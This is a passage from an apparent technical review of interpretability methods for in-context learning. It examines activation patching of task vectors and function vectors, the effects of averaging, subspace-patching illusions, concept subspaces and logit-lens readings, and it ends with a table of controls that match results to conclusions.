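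Patching in the state at the final colon also works better when the state comes from a prompt with more demonstrations. Li and colleagues extracted this state from prompts with up to 32 demonstrations and patched it into zero-shot prompts. On 12 of the 14 tasks, accuracy after the patch rose at roughly the same rate as ordinary few-shot accuracy, which suggests that the state at a single position combines evidence from many examples.

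The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models became much better at both with more demonstrations, but patching in states from 32-demonstration prompts recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy at all three model sizes. The models may never compress a counting task into one state, or the state may hold the rule but the zero-shot run may be unable to apply it. Overwriting the colon's state at a middle layer also erases any information about the target run's own list that has already been computed there.

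The same counting tasks transferred poorly in Qwen3 models, but so did English-to-French translation and picking the first of five words, both of which worked in Gemma. A failed transfer is therefore not necessarily due to the task itself.

### Tasks with several parts

Some of the prompts combined unrelated tasks. For example, given "Gambia, heavy, Game & Watch", the model had to answer "Banjul, light, Nintendo", giving a capital, an antonym and a manufacturer. Patching the final colon restored only the first part of these tasks. Scoring only the first word would have made this look like a complete transfer of the task.

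Li and colleagues looked for the later parts at the commas between the answers. They copied the state at each comma from a few-shot prompt onto the matching comma in a zero-shot run. This restored the next answer in 30% to 46% of cases in Gemma and 20% to 29% in Qwen3, but it almost never restored the answers after that. Copying the colon's state onto the commas restored the next answer in less than 1% of cases. The models seem to prepare each rule shortly before using it. The comma patches still restored fewer answers than patches for the same tasks alone, so part of the later rules may be located at the colon.

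On some tasks with longer answers, where the model repeats one operation or rearranges a whole list, patching one state at the colon, rather than several, was enough for the model to continue correctly. A successful patch thus shows only that the state covers the part of the task that the experiment scores.

### What averaging removes

Todd and colleagues built their function vectors by averaging over many prompts, while Hendel and colleagues and Li and colleagues used dummy queries to extract task vectors. Both methods remove some instance-level content before the test begins.

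Suppose that the last-token state for prompt $i$ is

$$h_i = t + s_i$$

where $t$ is the same for every prompt that teaches the task and $s_i$ depends on the items in that prompt. If the item parts are independent, average out to zero and have a typical length of $\sigma$, then the mean over $n$ prompts is

$$\bar{h} = t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i$$

and the item part of the mean has a typical length of only $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Let $t$ have length 1 and let $\sigma$ be 3. Item content then makes up 90% of the squared length of a single state, but only about 8% of the squared length of an average over 100 prompts. Patching in the average could set the task perfectly, although no state in an ordinary run looks much like it. Success would show that $t$ is sufficient. It wouldn't show that the original states lacked item content, or that the model ignored this content when it answered.

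Nor does $t$ have to be a rule, since a general preference for city names would also survive the averaging.

Using a dummy query removes less item-specific content than averaging states across prompts. A state from a prompt that ends in "plum" can still contain the answer for "plum", and the patched model could give that answer. If it answers the real query correctly instead, later layers must have used the task part of the state despite any content specific to "plum". Success with a dummy query is therefore more informative than success with an average, but it applies only at the chosen layer, and researchers choose the layer that gives the most correct answers. Counting how many errors match the dummy query's answer would help show how much item content remains.

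A more direct test would patch in the part of the state that averaging removes, the deviation $h_i - \bar{h}$, which is close to $s_i$ when $n$ is large. If adding this deviation to another run of the same task moves the output towards prompt $i$'s answer, the ordinary state contains information about that answer that averaging removes. Zheng and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing single and averaged states. They found that averaging hurt performance on sorting tasks but hardly affected it on knowledge tasks.

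### Sufficient and necessary states

Many studies report how much of a behaviour a patch restores. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses the formula

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where $\ell$ measures the behaviour in the source run (clean), the unpatched target run (corrupt) and the patched target run. Recovery is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the behaviour completely. The paper notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task" being tested. If the target has demonstrations with shuffled labels, for instance, the patch has to supply only the link between inputs and outputs. If the target has no demonstrations, the patch must also supply the answer format.

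Full recovery shows that a state is sufficient to restore the behavior, but not that it is necessary. For example, if a model can use either of two states, X or Y, patching in X can restore the behavior, yet removing X from a run that works may have no effect because the model can still use Y.

| How the model uses X and Y | Patching X into a run with neither | Removing X from a run with both |
|---|---|---|
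| Either state is enough | Restores the task | Does no harm |
| It needs both states | Has no effect | Stops the task |

In the top row, a researcher who only patches states would call X the task state, while one who only removes them would call it irrelevant. Cheng and Zhang's finding that noise at single demonstration positions did not hurt performance may be an example.

Removing a state can also mislead, because the network may compensate for the loss. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier evidence that normally inactive components can take over when researchers disable another. If removing a state doesn't hurt performance, the model can do without that state but may still ordinarily rely on it.

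### When a patch has no effect

A null result may come from the method of intervention. Li and colleagues could not restore tasks in Gemma 3 with function vectors, although the vectors worked in Qwen3. Patching the whole last-token state did restore tasks in the same Gemma models, so the models must have a state that can set a task. The researchers suspect that the added vectors were too weak, because Gemma's residual stream grows larger in later layers. A patch avoids this problem because it replaces the existing state instead of adding to it.

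The effect of a patch also depends on where the state is inserted. When Li and colleagues copied the state at the colon after "Q" onto the matching colon in a zero-shot prompt, it did little, but copying it onto the final colon partly restored some tasks. The state must therefore have contained usable information that had no effect at the matching position. A failed transfer between matching positions thus doesn't show that the source state lacks the rule, which weakens the contrast between the final colon and the other tokens.

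A search over layers can miss an effect if it skips too many layers. Li and colleagues tested every third layer in the two smaller Gemma models and every sixth in the largest. This was enough to find states that worked, but it could have missed a state that exists for only two or three layers.

A patch may also fail because the target prompt's demonstrations compete with it. In the France and Japan example, later attention heads could use those demonstrations to rebuild the language rule at the last token, so the model would answer "Japanese" even if the patched state encoded the capital rule. Repeating the patch in a prompt that contains only Japan and an arrow would test this. If the model then answered "Tokyo", the patched state would be sufficient to produce the capital by itself but unable to override the demonstrations.

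Replacing the states at every position at one layer is also a useful check that the intervention works. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, this should reproduce the source prompt's answer, because later layers receive nothing from the target prompt. If it doesn't, the experiment probably contains an error.

### Patching part of a vector

Patching a whole state moves the task, the query and any partial answer together. To separate them, researchers can patch a subspace, meaning only the part of the vector that lies along certain directions. For source state $h_S$, target state $h_T$ and a single direction $v$ of length 1, the patched state is

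$$h_T' = h_T + (v^{\top}h_S - v^{\top}h_T)\,v$$

Unlike a whole patched state, the result usually comes from no real run of the model. Makelov and colleagues show how this can create an illusion. Take a layer whose output has two coordinates. One distinguishes the source from the target, but no later component reads it. The other can change the answer, but it is zero in both prompts. Let the source state be $(1,0)$ and the target state $(-1,0)$. Patching the whole vector has no effect, because the coordinate that matters stays at zero. But patching along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

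$$h_T' = (-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,1)$$

The patch has activated the coordinate that changes the answer, so the layer seems to store the task even though the model doesn't use this route for either prompt. Makelov and colleagues found real examples of this illusion when models identify a name in a sentence and when they recall facts. They argue that subspaces of MLP layers are especially prone to it, more so than subspaces of the residual stream. The example also suggests that if patching part of a component changes the answer but patching all of it doesn't, the part may be working through a route the model doesn't use.

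Researchers dispute how often an intervention succeeds only by activating hidden circuits. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention produce states the model doesn't naturally reach, and that these states can activate hidden circuits whose output seems to confirm the hypothesis. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which successful interventions depended on them.

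The risk was greatest when an algorithm searched for a direction that would produce the desired output. On a task about "he" and "she", most of the planted pathways were kinds that cause unusual activity in individual units. When these pathways were present, they accounted for most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the search's successful patches. When Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions the model really uses, it still found successful patches, mostly through the planted pathways.

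In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on such unusual activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the restricted search's successes on a verb-agreement task relied on it. The low figures may be underestimates, because the test is unreliable when every unit stays within its normal range. Neither task used demonstrations, so these rates may not apply to in-context learning. Whole-state task vectors should be less prone to this problem, because researchers search only for a layer, not a direction.

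### Controls for a concept subspace

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used patching to look for a small subspace that carries the relation taught by demonstrations. The experiment used Llama 3 8B and 34 relations, such as country to capital. Accuracy was 40% in the baseline and 66% with 12 correct demonstrations. Patching a 73-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional last-token state raised accuracy to 60.5%, which is 79% of the 26-point gain from demonstrations. Patching the other 4,023 dimensions left accuracy at 40%.

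One experiment compared subspaces of the same size by patching in a state from a prompt that taught another relation, to make the model switch to that relation. The model switched in 58.8% of cases with the learned subspace, 2.3% with a random one and 3.3% with one estimated from an unrelated task, compared with 2.5% without a patch. The effect therefore depends on which directions the patch changes, not just on how many.

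These controls don't show that the directions hold a rule. Tang and colleagues found the subspace by looking for directions in the state that vary with the output vectors of the correct answers, so it could easily include a direction that encodes "Paris" or "Tokyo". They patched at layer 30 of 32, by which point the model may have nearly finished computing its answer. Because the query was the same in both runs, transferring either the answer or the rule could explain the recovery. The random-subspace control doesn't resolve this, since 73 random directions would on average capture less than 2% of the squared difference between two states, whatever the difference encodes. A better test would use different queries in the two runs.

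Tang and colleagues also added noise to the state, either inside the concept subspace or outside it. Noise about twice as large as the state reduced accuracy to little more than 20% when added inside the subspace, but left it at roughly two thirds when added outside. This is weaker evidence that the model needs the subspace than it seems, because the total amount of noise was the same in both cases, so each of the subspace's 73 directions received about seven times as much as each of the other 4,023. Noise in a random 73-dimensional subspace would be a fairer comparison.

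Adding few-shot changes from the remaining dimensions alone to zero-shot runs gave 39% accuracy with one demonstration and 58% with 12. The paper therefore describes the subspace as the main, but not the only, carrier of the recoverable signal.

### Steering without a readable answer

Li and colleagues could read the task in some states, but those states couldn't restore it. Nadaf found the reverse, vectors that steer a model towards answers that don't seem readable in its states. Like Luo and colleagues, Nadaf looked for the answers with the logit lens, which converts the state at each layer into words.

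The comparison covered 12 tasks in each of six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations, adding a function vector gave more than 10% accuracy even though the correct answer was among the lens's top ten words in no more than 10% of cases at any layer. The opposite occurred in only three combinations. On the capitals task in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector gave 88% accuracy, while the answer was among the lens's top ten words in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer.

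The vectors worked best when added at early layers. In the cases where the lens could read an answer, it often became readable more than 20 layers later. These lens readings come from runs without steering and suggest that the model hadn't already found the answer by that point, as one would expect if the vector sets a rule that later layers still have to apply.

Lens readings from steered runs differed between models. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering raised the lens's success on object colours from 1% to 92%. In Llama, the highest reading for capitals was only 7.8%. Nadaf suggests that the vectors may work by redirecting attention or by changing what the MLP layers do. But part of the gap between accuracy and lens readings could come from the scoring. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual next-token prediction, so any answer the model gives immediately must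 be readable there. Nadaf's accuracy measure accepts the answer anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the lens measure counts only the answer's first token in the next position.

Whether the answer can be read from the states also depends on the decoder. Nadaf trained a small neural network to recover the answers and a control network on shuffled labels. The first network found the answer in five of the ten combinations. Three of the other five involve object colours. In those three, the network's top ten guesses included the right colour 82% to 88% of the time, but the control did at least as well. Since only a few colours are common, ten guesses usually include the right one. These results don't show whether the states contain the colour.

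### Matching results to conclusions

The table lists the conclusion that each pattern of results permits and a control for its main rival explanation.

| Result | Conclusion it permits | Main rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe identifies the task | The state distinguishes this task from the others tested | The probe uses vocabulary | Probe tasks with shared vocabulary, then patch the state |
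| The model applies the source's rule to the target's query | The state is sufficient to set the task in that prompt | The patch only favours a type of word | Use two rules with the same inputs and labels |
| An averaged state restores the task | Something common to the source prompts is sufficient | It is a shared preference for certain outputs, not a rule | Average over prompts for a different rule with the same inputs and labels |
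| A patch restores the answer to a query that both prompts share | The state is sufficient for that answer | The answer moved, not the rule | Use different queries |
| Removing a state does no harm | The model can do the task without it | Another copy or a backup component takes over | Remove the possible substitutes together |
| A patch has no effect | This intervention is not sufficient in this prompt | The layer or position is wrong, or the target's demonstrations override the patch | Test more layers and positions, and a target without demonstrations |
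| Patching a subspace changes the answer | These directions can control the output | The patch activates a route the model does not normally use | Patch the whole component, and remove the subspace from an ordinary run |
| A vector steers the model but no answer is readable | The vector can work without a readable answer in the states tested | The decoder is too weak, or the two measures score different tokens | Use a stronger probe with a shuffled-label control, and score the same token |
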